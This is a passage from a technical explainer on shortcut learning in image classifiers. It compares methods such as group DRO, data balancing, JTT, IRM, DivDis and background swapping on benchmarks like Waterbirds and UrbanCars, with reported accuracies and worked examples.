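Simpler methods do nearly as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of giving the groups equal influence. One draws training images from each group equally often, so images from small groups are repeated many times. The other deletes images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, deletion leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

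Worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with equal sampling, 89.1% with deletion and 87.1% with group DRO. These differences are within the variation between training runs. Deletion was about seven times as fast as group DRO across the four datasets Idrissi and colleagues used, two of which consist of text. On one of the text datasets, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. The shortcut in that dataset is a negation word such as "never", which occurs in only a small share of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that strict balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation.

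Repeating an image doesn't have the same effect as deleting others when a network can fit all its training data. In the max-margin example, one cow on a beach was enough to move all the weight from the ground to the animal. A hundred copies of the picture would have had the same effect, since each copy repeats a condition that the weights already have to meet. In general, counting some images more heavily doesn't change the max-margin solution, so if that solution is a network that has memorised the exceptions, repeating them won't change it.

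Deleting training images changes how many a network must memorise under each rule. Suppose we keep the 50 images in which the ground is misleading and only 50 of the other 950. A network that follows the ground still has to memorise 50 images, while one that follows the animal has to memorise only about 10, down from 100. Following the animal now requires less memorisation than following the ground.

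The results fit this account. Idrissi and colleagues found that allowing only weak regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, by 12 points with equal sampling, 10.3 with group DRO and 1.5 with deletion. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that larger classifiers did worse on the rare groups when the researchers reweighted the images, but better when they deleted some. Because 224 pictures are enough for Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either such tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data.

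Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and developers can balance the two labels without knowing the backgrounds. Balancing had little effect in the same experiments. Ordinary training scored 85.5%, drawing the two labels equally often scored 86.1%, and deleting landbirds at random until the labels were equal scored 82.4%, perhaps because this also removed some of the few landbirds on water. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy can collapse during training when images of the rarer label are repeated or given more weight. On Waterbirds, deleting some images and then drawing the two labels equally often from the rest worked better than either step alone.

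### Exceptions in the validation set

The 85.5% for ordinary training is far above the original 60.0%, probably because of how Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty. They kept the combination and the point in training that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, a separate set of images used for such choices. Ordinary training in this comparison therefore also used the group labels, though not to adjust the network's weights.

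Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. Using the group labels in training as well helped less. When settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy for both methods, group DRO was 7 points better than ordinary training on average.

Waterbirds makes it unusually easy to tune for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird in the validation set on the opposite background, so about 600 of its roughly 1,200 images are exceptions, compared with only about 240 in the much larger training set. They point out that developers would normally split off part of their skewed training data for validation, which would make this tuning harder and noisier. A validation set of the same size made that way would have 5% exceptions and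 only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single mistake would change the score for that group by 7 points.

### Choosing more varied images

Developers often train on a small part of a large collection to save time, and their choice of images affects how many images that break the correlation remain. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy, the usual score, stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

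*Mind the Tail* describes a way of choosing images that favours rarely seen content. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's features as a long list of mostly zero values, to get a set of "concepts". Each concept tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a beak or a hand. The method scores a subset by adding up ln(1 + s) over all concepts, where s is the concept's total strength in the chosen images. Another image that shows a concept at strength 1 adds 0.41 to the score if s is 1, but only 0.01 if s is already 100. The method also credits each image with concepts found in similar images, which keeps outliers from filling the subset.

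The researchers tested the method on subsets of 10%, about 480 images. In the table, a "matched" subset has as many images from each of the four groups as the method's subset, but the researchers chose the images within each group differently. The last column gives the share of test birds that the network labelled correctly on all four backgrounds the researchers tried.

| Subset | Exceptions | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on every background |
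|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Matched, random images | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Matched, difficult images | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Matched, easy images | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Full method | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

Raising the number of exceptions from about 19 images to 90 accounts for 11.4 points of the method's 16.3-point advantage over random choice. The rest must come from which images it picks within each group. That choice can also cancel the benefit of the extra exceptions, as happened with the difficult images. Some of those images may be mislabeled, like the meadowlarks labeled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared selection methods on ten datasets and also found that a subset with a weaker spurious correlation doesn't reliably produce a better classifier.

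The method doesn't need anyone to mark the exceptions, but the same paper reports 80.1% for training on all the images, so choosing a subset this way saves computing time but doesn't remove the shortcut. Group labels allow a much better choice. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% with 224 images, of which 112 were exceptions. That is not many more than the 90 here, but it was half of their set. The two studies tuned their networks differently, so only part of the gap is due to the choice of images.

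### A comparison under one protocol

Published results for group DRO on Waterbirds agree fairly well, while those for ordinary training vary widely. The table gives worst-group accuracy from four comparisons. The first is from a later experiment in the group DRO study, which searched more widely for good settings.

| Comparison | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
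| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 72.6% | – | 86.5% |
| Alavi | 74.1% | – | 86.3% |

The improvement from group DRO therefore ranges from 1.6 to 27.7 points, depending mostly on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training. The highest figure for group DRO, 91.4%, includes the adjustment for small groups.

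Alavi's comparison is the most recent of the four and probably the closest to what a developer would see without much tuning. Alavi used the same pretrained network and optimiser for all methods and evaluated each network at the end of training instead of at its best point. Group DRO gained 12.2 points on Waterbirds. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 80.5%. It helped much less on the harder version of Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 34.1% to 40.2%.

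In Alavi's comparison on Waterbirds, refitting only the last layer on balanced groups scored 92.2%, better than group DRO, though refitting can draw on the many exceptions in the validation set. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that group DRO corrected the shortcut more strongly on most of its datasets but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, group DRO got only about half of the exceptions right, and its accuracy on the common groups fell.

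### The cost of marking exceptions

To sort images into groups, someone must already know what the shortcut is and record it for every image. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call this a strong assumption. This work is easy to overlook in Waterbirds, because the researchers pasted in the backgrounds and so knew what each one was. With ordinary photographs, a person has to label each background by eye, and some pictures, such as a duck on a muddy bank, fit neither the land nor the water category.

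The group labels needn't be perfect. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels used by group DRO with labels for a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as wearing glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But developers still need to know roughly which attribute is causing the problem to choose a related label.

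Each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, and the rarest groups soon have few or no images. If the four shortcuts in Alavi's cat and dog pictures vary independently, all four point to the wrong class in about one image in 160,000, and the training set had only 8,000 images. Group DRO reached only 34.4% accuracy on the worst group, even though it had all the group labels.

Nobody can label a shortcut before someone notices it. For example, nobody could have sorted PASCAL VOC's horse pictures by whether they had a source tag until someone spotted the tag.

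## Training when no such images are marked or none exist

A training set can contain unnoticed exceptions to a shortcut. An algorithm may be able to find them, or at least a set of images in which they are common. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, there are no exceptions to find, and the information that separates the cow from the grass has to come from somewhere else.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

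Partway through ordinary training on Waterbirds, a network can still get about half of the exceptions wrong, but only a few per cent of the other images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes in place of group labels. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it has memorised the training images.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
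3. Add many extra copies of these images to the training set.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%. Group DRO, which needs group labels for every training image, reached 91.4% on the worst group in the same comparison.

The first network got 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land wrong, so JTT copied those 49. But they made up only 19% of the copied images. Liu and colleagues' reported rates imply that another 27% were landbirds on water and slightly more than half were waterbirds on water, which are not exceptions. Copying the waterbirds on water still helped, probably because waterbirds are the rarer label. Without those copies, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When the researchers replaced every copied image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only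 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the mix of groups, as the balancing methods do.

The length of the first training run matters. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the images worked well, but a network trained for much longer stops getting the exceptions wrong. Liu and colleagues chose the length, and the number of copies, using a validation set with marked groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. A marked set of 119 images was enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave only 76.0%. Marking even these images requires knowing what the shortcut is.

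*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses the first network to sort all the training images into two groups. Its method, EIIL, freezes the network and searches for the split that makes the labels of images with the same network output differ most between the groups. If the network classifies by the ground, the most extreme split puts cows on grass and camels on sand in one group, and cows on sand and camels on grass in the other. Grass then goes with "cow" in the first group and "camel" in the second. A method such as group DRO can use the two groups to train a new network.

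On Waterbirds, most of the exceptions ended up in the same group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, and average accuracy hardly changed. Group DRO with the real group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%.

EIIL can do harm if the first network has learned the core feature. Creager and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, and the colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images. Ordinary training therefore produced a network that relied on colour, and EIIL corrected this. When the researchers made fewer than 10% of the labels wrong, shape became the more reliable cue and ordinary training did well, but EIIL did badly because it split the images based on shape.

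### Finding what the mistakes share

Suppose a network calls a landbird on a lake a waterbird. Whatever this picture has in common with pictures of real waterbirds, and leads to the answer "waterbird", can't be what the label means. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for such common elements in the network's features. They search for a few directions in feature space that are enough, on their own, to produce the network's answer both for images it gets right and for images it gets wrong. Then they refit the last layer to minimise

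(loss using all the features) / (loss using only those directions).

The new last layer should predict the label well from all the features and badly from the suspected shortcut. The method needs held-out images with ordinary labels, but nobody has to mark the groups.

In Zheng and colleagues' own test, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 80.3% to 90.8%. But refitting the last layer on the same held-out images, without searching for shortcuts, gave 90.3%. Half of those images are exceptions, so an ordinary refit already learns from plenty of them. The search made more difference on CelebA, where accuracy was 83.4% with it and 72.2% without it. On a collection of chest X-rays, the method still helped when the researchers replaced the directions it had found with random ones, so its success isn't good evidence that it had found the shortcut.

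Alavi's comparison includes all three methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy and the labels that each method needs besides the ordinary training labels.

| Method | Extra labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious (harder version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 20.0% | 34.1% |
| EIIL | None | 76.8% | 25.1% | 29.9% |
| JTT | Groups, on validation images | 80.6% | 71.2% | 26.6% |
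| ShortcutProbe | Classes, on validation images | 85.6% | 88.5% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO | Groups, on training and validation images | 86.3% | 80.5% | 40.2% |

JTT can probably do better on Waterbirds than the table shows, because Alavi could not run the published schedule and trained the first network for only one pass through the training data. EIIL, the only one of the three that needs no extra labels, gained little. ShortcutProbe nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds and beat it on UrbanCars, but it didn't help on Spawrious. It learns from the network's mistakes, and the network made almost none on the validation set, which Alavi split off from the training pictures because Spawrious has no validation set of its own.

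### Two rules that fit equally well

The problem is worse when the training set contains only cows on grass and camels on sand.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Labelled "cow" | No images |
| Camel | No images | Labelled "camel" |

A rule based on the animal and one based on the ground both label every training image correctly, but they give opposite labels to every cow on sand and camel on grass. A network that uses the ground makes no mistakes in training, so JTT has no misclassified images to copy. Group DRO has no images in two of its four groups.

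If each cue is sometimes wrong, even a training set with all four combinations may not settle which one to use. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary cues, which we can turn into a story about animals. Pictures of cows and camels come from two countries, half from each. There are two possible versions of how often the animal's shape and the ground agree with the label:

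| Pictures | Version A: shape | Version A: ground | Version B: shape | Version B: ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Country 2 | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Both, mixed | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

In version A, the shape is equally reliable in both countries but the reliability of the ground varies, so a developer who wants a classifier for a third country should rely on the shape. In version B, the roles are reversed. Once the pictures from both countries are mixed, the two versions have the same share of each combination of shape, ground and label. In both, for example, the shape agrees with the label and the ground doesn't in 11.25% of the images. An algorithm that receives only the mixture can't tell the versions apart, so whichever cue it picks will be wrong in one of them.

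Lin and colleagues prove that the problem in this example arises for all mixed data of the kind they consider. Another process would always produce exactly the same images and labels but have different stable features, meaning features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere. More data from the same mixture therefore can't help. An algorithm can identify the stable features only if it has further information or makes an assumption that happens to be right.

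The methods that learn from mistakes assume that the cue a network picks up first is the shortcut. To test this, Lin and colleagues made a second version of the coloured digits, in which the label really follows the colour and the shape is the shortcut. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original version and 17.8% on the new one, where guessing would give 50%. It had treated colour as the shortcut both times. Ordinary training, which prefers the colour, scored 14.5% on the original and 80.1% on the new version. For photographs of animals the assumption is often reasonable, since backgrounds tend to be large and easy to recognise, but the images and labels alone don't guarantee it.

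### Keeping the sources apart

In the example with two countries, a developer can tell the versions apart by keeping each country's images separate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues build a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They note that shuffling the images destroys the information about what changes between sources, so their method, IRM, keeps the images in separate "environments", each collected under its own conditions. An environment could be a country, a hospital or a camera trap site.

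IRM trains a model to find features for which the same last layer is best in every environment. This should exclude the ground in version A. The best weight for a cue is ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the ground is 1.39 in country 1 and 2.20 in country 2, so no single weight is best in both. The best weight for the shape is 1.10 in both countries.

Checking every possible last layer during training would be slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the network's scores by a number w, which stays at 1, and calculate how fast the loss in each environment would change if w changed slightly. Training then minimises the sum, over all environments e, of

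Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw)²,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope dRₑ/dw isn't zero, the network's scores are too large or too small for that environment.

For a classifier that uses only the ground, the best weight on the mixed pictures is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Its slope is then 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 0.087, in country 1 and −0.087 in country 2. A classifier that uses only the shape, with weight 1.10, has a slope of zero in both. The ground classifier still fits the labels better, with losses that add up to 0.85 across the two countries, compared with 1.12 for the shape classifier. So λ has to be above about 19 for the shape classifier to have the lower total, and higher still for it to beat a classifier that uses both cues.

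IRM works well on the coloured digits when it is given the environments. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it reached 66.4% on the original version and 84.7% on the version where colour is the right answer, compared with 72.1% and 85.0% for networks that had access only to the right cue. The environments therefore supplied the information that EIIL had to infer.

Results on photographs have been much less consistent. Creager and colleagues cite a comparison across several image benchmarks in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training once researchers chose every method's settings carefully and fairly. In Alavi's experiments, IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 77.1% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 66.7% on UrbanCars, but lowered it from 44.8% to 34.3% on CelebA. IRM used group labels for all the training images, and group DRO did better with the same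 labels on all three datasets.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear last layer can fail to find the stable features even with unlimited data from infinitely many environments. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) illustrates a more practical problem with an artificial cow and camel task in which the background signal is 100 times as strong as the animal signal. The more features there are, the more likely it is that a classifier can fit every training image using the background features alone. Its loss and the slope of that loss are then close to zero in every environment, so IRM's penalty does little to discourage using the background. Group DRO has the same weakness when a network memorises its training images.

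A single collection can rule out grass as the meaning of "cow" if only 80% of its cows stand on grass, as *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out. This reasoning treats every picture as its own environment and gives the same answer as the elimination rule. But the standard is so strict that if a few of the pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, it rules out the animal as well.

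Developers who have no ready-made environments may still have a record of when or where each picture was taken. Lin and colleagues use such records to divide the images into environments, choosing the division that maximizes the IRM penalty. They report results comparable to IRM with the true environments, and they prove which conditions the records must meet. Roughly, the shortcut's reliability must vary with the time or place, while the core feature's must stay the same.

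### Classifiers that disagree

Unlabelled pictures also provide information, and they are often easy to collect. If a developer has some unlabelled photographs of cows on beaches, a program can detect that the animal rule and the ground rule give different answers for them. A person then needs to label only enough of these photographs to show which rule is right.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with one network that has two output layers, called heads. Both heads learn to classify the labelled images correctly. On the unlabelled images, an extra term in the loss pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Making them give opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because a head that always reverses the other's answer can rely on the same cue. The animal rule and the ground rule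 are independent in a set where all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common.

In this method, DivDis, a person then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the head that gets more of them right is kept. On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training, 26.5% with JTT, 47.1% with group DRO and 82.4% with DivDis, which used 16 extra labels.

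Only DivDis had the unlabelled images in that comparison, and they came from the usual validation set, which contains many exceptions. In a fairer test, the other methods got extra labelled images, but DivDis with 4 labels still did better than ordinary training with 128 added exceptions or a last layer refitted on 128 balanced images. Lee and colleagues also trained two ordinary networks for comparison, and these reached a worst-group accuracy of only 34.8%, so training several networks doesn't help much unless something makes them differ.

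The improvement was smaller for a naturally occurring shortcut. X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

In Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, the classifiers are separate networks that learn one after the other. The first trains in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to "cow", the penalty for an image is

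−ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

Suppose the first network classifies by the ground and gives a cow on a beach a 0.1 probability of being a cow. If the second network also gives 0.1, the penalty is 1.71, but if it gives 0.9, the penalty is only 0.20. In the two-by-two example, a second network that disagrees with the ground rule about every cow on sand and every camel on grass must be classifying by the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two cues that both predict the label perfectly, provided that the unlabelled images cover the combinations missing from training.

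One test of D-BAT used digits whose colour and shape always agreed in training. When the colours were random, accuracy was 12.3% after ordinary training, barely above guessing, and 90.2% with D-BAT. D-BAT also worked when the unlabelled images showed digits that weren't part of the task. On pictures that combined a digit with a car or truck, it raised accuracy on the vehicles from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images contained frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

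The choice of unlabelled images can also introduce a new shortcut. If they all come from a different camera, for instance, the second network may learn to recognise the camera and reverse its answers on those images, while still using the ground to classify the original images. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another cue.

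Both methods also become harder to use as the number of cues grows. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head for the hardest picture was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for their reported upper bound and 50% for guessing. A photograph of a cow has many more than four cues, and two heads that disagree may be using the sky and the grass rather than the cow.

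### Asking which meaning was intended

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, calls this kind of problem an "inductive ambiguity." More than one fairly simple concept fits the examples, and the learner needs to find out which one the user had in mind. In the tank story, a person looking at the photographs might notice that they differ in both the tanks and the weather, and ask which difference matters. Arbital proposes that a program should do the same instead of settling on the simplest concept.

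Programs that request labels from people already exist, but they often choose images that don't help with this problem. A program that has learned "bright picture" will typically test the boundary of that concept, so it might show the user random patterns of medium brightness. The user sees no tank in any of them and labels them accordingly. The program then narrows its concept to very bright pictures, which is more precise but still wrong. A photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would distinguish "tank" from "bright picture", but the program has no basis for selecting one until "tank" is among its candidate meanings for the label.

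DivDis produces more useful questions because it first learns two rules and then looks for pictures on which they disagree. Arbital also suggests preventing a program from learning the same concept again, to see whether it can find a different one that fits. D-BAT is one way to do this. Neither method can produce a question about a meaning that none of its classifiers has learned, and the person who answers has to see a picture whose label depends on which candidate meaning is correct.

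In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a moderately sophisticated system could probably predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar picture. If so, the main difficulty would be building a system that acts on people's preferences about when it should ask, rather than one that notices the ambiguity.

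## Editing the background and other cues

If every cow in a collection of pictures stands on grass, a developer can create an exception by cutting out a cow, pasting it onto a beach and keeping the label "cow". Under the elimination rule, the new picture rules out grass as the meaning of "cow", just as a real photograph of a cow on a beach would. The information missing from the original pictures comes from a person's decision that the label should stay the same after the edit.

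### Making the missing pictures

Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Find the object with a mask, which marks every pixel as either object or background.
2. Cut out the object and fill the hole it leaves.
3. Paste the object onto a background chosen at random, whatever the object's label.
4. Train the network on the new picture with the object's label.

With two labels, a random background agrees with the correct label half of the time, so its weight in Alavi's voting model falls to ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. The weight reaches zero only if the developer edits all the pictures. Suppose half of them keep their original backgrounds, which agree with the label 95% of the time. The background then agrees with the label in 72.5% of all the training images, and its weight falls from 2.94 to 0.97.

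Alavi also trains the network to give the same answer before and after the edit by adding a loss. This loss is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all labels, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives label i on the original picture and qᵢ is the probability it gives on the edited one. If the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a cow in a meadow and 0.90 for the same cow on a beach, the added loss is 0.02. If the probability on the beach is 0.20 instead, the added loss is 1.34.

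### Edits compared with attention penalties

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg use two kinds of edit in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. One keeps the object and replaces the background, for instance with random noise. The other removes the object and fills the hole to match the surroundings. They train the network to reject the original label for images with the object removed, which is equivalent to giving it an empty meadow labelled "not cow".

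Researchers can also use a mask without editing any pictures. For each background pixel, the training program calculates how much the score for the correct label would change if the pixel changed slightly. It then averages the squares of these values, multiplies the average by a number that sets the strength of the penalty, and adds the result to the loss. This discourages the network from relying on the background.

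The table shows how these methods did on Waterbirds. The last column combines landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so its figures are not worst-group accuracies.

| Training | Matching backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Attention penalty | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Attention penalty, 100 times as strong | 97.6% | 72.4% |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
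| Bird removed | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both edits | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Both edits and attention penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The penalty alone helped very little. On the mismatched pictures, the stronger version raised a score for how well the heatmap picks out the bird from 48.8 to 57.7 out of 100, as intended, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points. A likely reason is that the penalty limits the network's response to small changes in the pixels, whereas replacing a forest with a lake changes thousands of pixels by a lot.

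The edits helped much less on real photographs. Chang and colleagues also used the camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest to test whether a classifier works at new sites. The AUC was 0.702 with ordinary training, 0.709 with the background replaced by noise, 0.722 with the attention penalty, and 0.740 with the best combination. Repeated runs of the same method typically differed by 0.01 to 0.02, so only the best combination's improvement is clearly more than chance. New sites also differ in lighting and camera type, which replacing the background doesn't address.

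### Swapping backgrounds with rough masks

Drawing an exact outline around the object in every training picture takes a lot of work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduces this work with AutoBackSwap. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours dividing each of 287 pictures into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marking the squares that contained part of the bird. A small network learned from these marked squares to find the birds in the remaining training pictures, about 94% of the set.

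AutoBackSwap makes two masks from this network's output. The strict mask cuts out the bird with as little scenery as possible. The looser mask removes anything that might be bird from the background, and a pretrained image generator fills the hole. The program then rotates, resizes and shifts the bird before pasting it onto a background from another training picture. To choose the background, it picks one of the two labels at random, then a picture with that label, so nobody has to record which backgrounds show land or water.

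The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the usual training set and with a version that has no exceptions to the pairing of bird and background. Chang and colleagues' method used exact outlines for all the training pictures.

| Method | Usual training set | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| New last layer, balanced groups (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
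| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

AutoBackSwap's score fell by only about a point when all exceptions were removed from the training data, because it creates its own exceptions. Group DRO and DFR, which give more weight to existing exceptions, did worse than ordinary training when there were none.

Roder and Schweighofer also built a set of artificial pictures in which the setting, such as a city or a highway, predicts the type of vehicle. On the worst group, ordinary training scored 9.5% and AutoBackSwap scored 87.2%. Replacing AutoBackSwap's rough learned masks with exact outlines raised its score to 90.1%.

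Masks that are too small do much more damage than masks that are too large. If a mask misses part of a bird, that part can stay in the background and end up behind a bird with a different label. The quality of the filling matters less, since using the picture's average colour instead of the image generator lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

AutoBackSwap handles only backgrounds, so it would not help with a watermark printed across the object. For other local cues, a person can remove the cue by hand from a few pictures, then use the pairs of original and edited pictures to change the network's weights directly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, did this for a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to use the coloured patches stuck to the skin in some pictures of benign lesions.

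The method treats a layer of the network as a memory that turns input features into output features. It finds the layer where changing the weights should do the most to correct the network's response to the patch. It then adjusts that layer so that a picture with the patch produces the same output features as the cleaned copy, while changing the layer's response to other inputs as little as possible.

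The network was initially right on 87.5% of the pictures with patches and 61.5% of those without, a gap of 26 points. A correction based on ten cleaned pictures reduced the gap to 1.5 points, while ordinary further training on ten cleaned pictures reduced it only to 21. After the correction, accuracy on the pictures without patches was almost the same (61.0%), so the correction removed the shortcut but did not make the network better at recognising lesions.

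### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but ordinary photographs often have several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study multiple shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object to its right. The labels are "urban" for cars such as sedans and "country" for vehicles such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to things like fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in places like forest roads, next to things like cows.

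Each shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or one picture in 400.

The network trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as the training set. The table shows how many percentage points lower each network scored when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong label.

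| Training | Wrong background | Wrong nearby object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, only backgrounds marked | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only nearby objects marked | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both marked | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO received labels for only one shortcut, the network relied less on that shortcut and more on the other. Li and colleagues named this effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. A developer who labeled the backgrounds and tested only for background shortcuts would see a clear improvement and miss the increased reliance on the other shortcut.

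Methods that look for exceptions among a network's mistakes have the same problem, because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training pictures, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the nearby object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT copies the pictures that a first network gets wrong, then trains a second network. The second network therefore relied more on the nearby object when the first had trained for one pass, and more on the background when the first had trained for two.

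Li and colleagues responded with Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each type of edit, such as a new background or a new nearby object. A small classifier estimates which type of edit a test picture most resembles, and the network uses that estimate to weight the last layers' scores. The developer doesn't need to mark shortcuts in individual pictures but must know which types to expect.

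Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet. Adding the watermark from ImageNet-W raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before training with edited backgrounds and by 36 points after. This is weak evidence, much less clear than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures. Over all 1,000 labels, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly less after the training than before (25.0 points instead of 25.4).

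### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

The voting model can explain the Whac-A-Mole effect. Suppose the object agrees with the label in 90% of the training pictures, the background in 95% and a watermark in 85%. Their weights are then 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives the total in favour of the correct label for pictures in which the object itself is clear. To neutralise a cue, the developer makes it random in training, which reduces its weight to zero. (The totals come from unrounded weights.)

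| Neutralised in training | Both shortcuts right | Background wrong | Watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.88 | 0.99 | 3.41 | −2.48 |
| Watermark | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Background | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

When training neutralises no cues, the classifier correctly labels a cow on a beach if the picture has the watermark that usually goes with cows, because the cow and the watermark together outweigh the sand (2.20 + 1.73 − 2.94 = 0.99). When training neutralises the watermark, the classifier gets the same picture wrong, because the cow alone doesn't outweigh the sand (−0.75). In these pictures, the watermark shortcut had been offsetting the stronger background shortcut.

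If training neutralises the background instead, the classifier gets every group right, even though it still uses the watermark. Alavi proves that, in this model, the classifier gets all groups with a clear object right as soon as the object's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, so it makes sense to neutralise the heaviest shortcuts first. The lowest total in each row also rises with each shortcut neutralised, from −2.48 with none to −0.75 or 0.46 with one and 2.20 with two. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls in this model, although accuracy on a particular group can.

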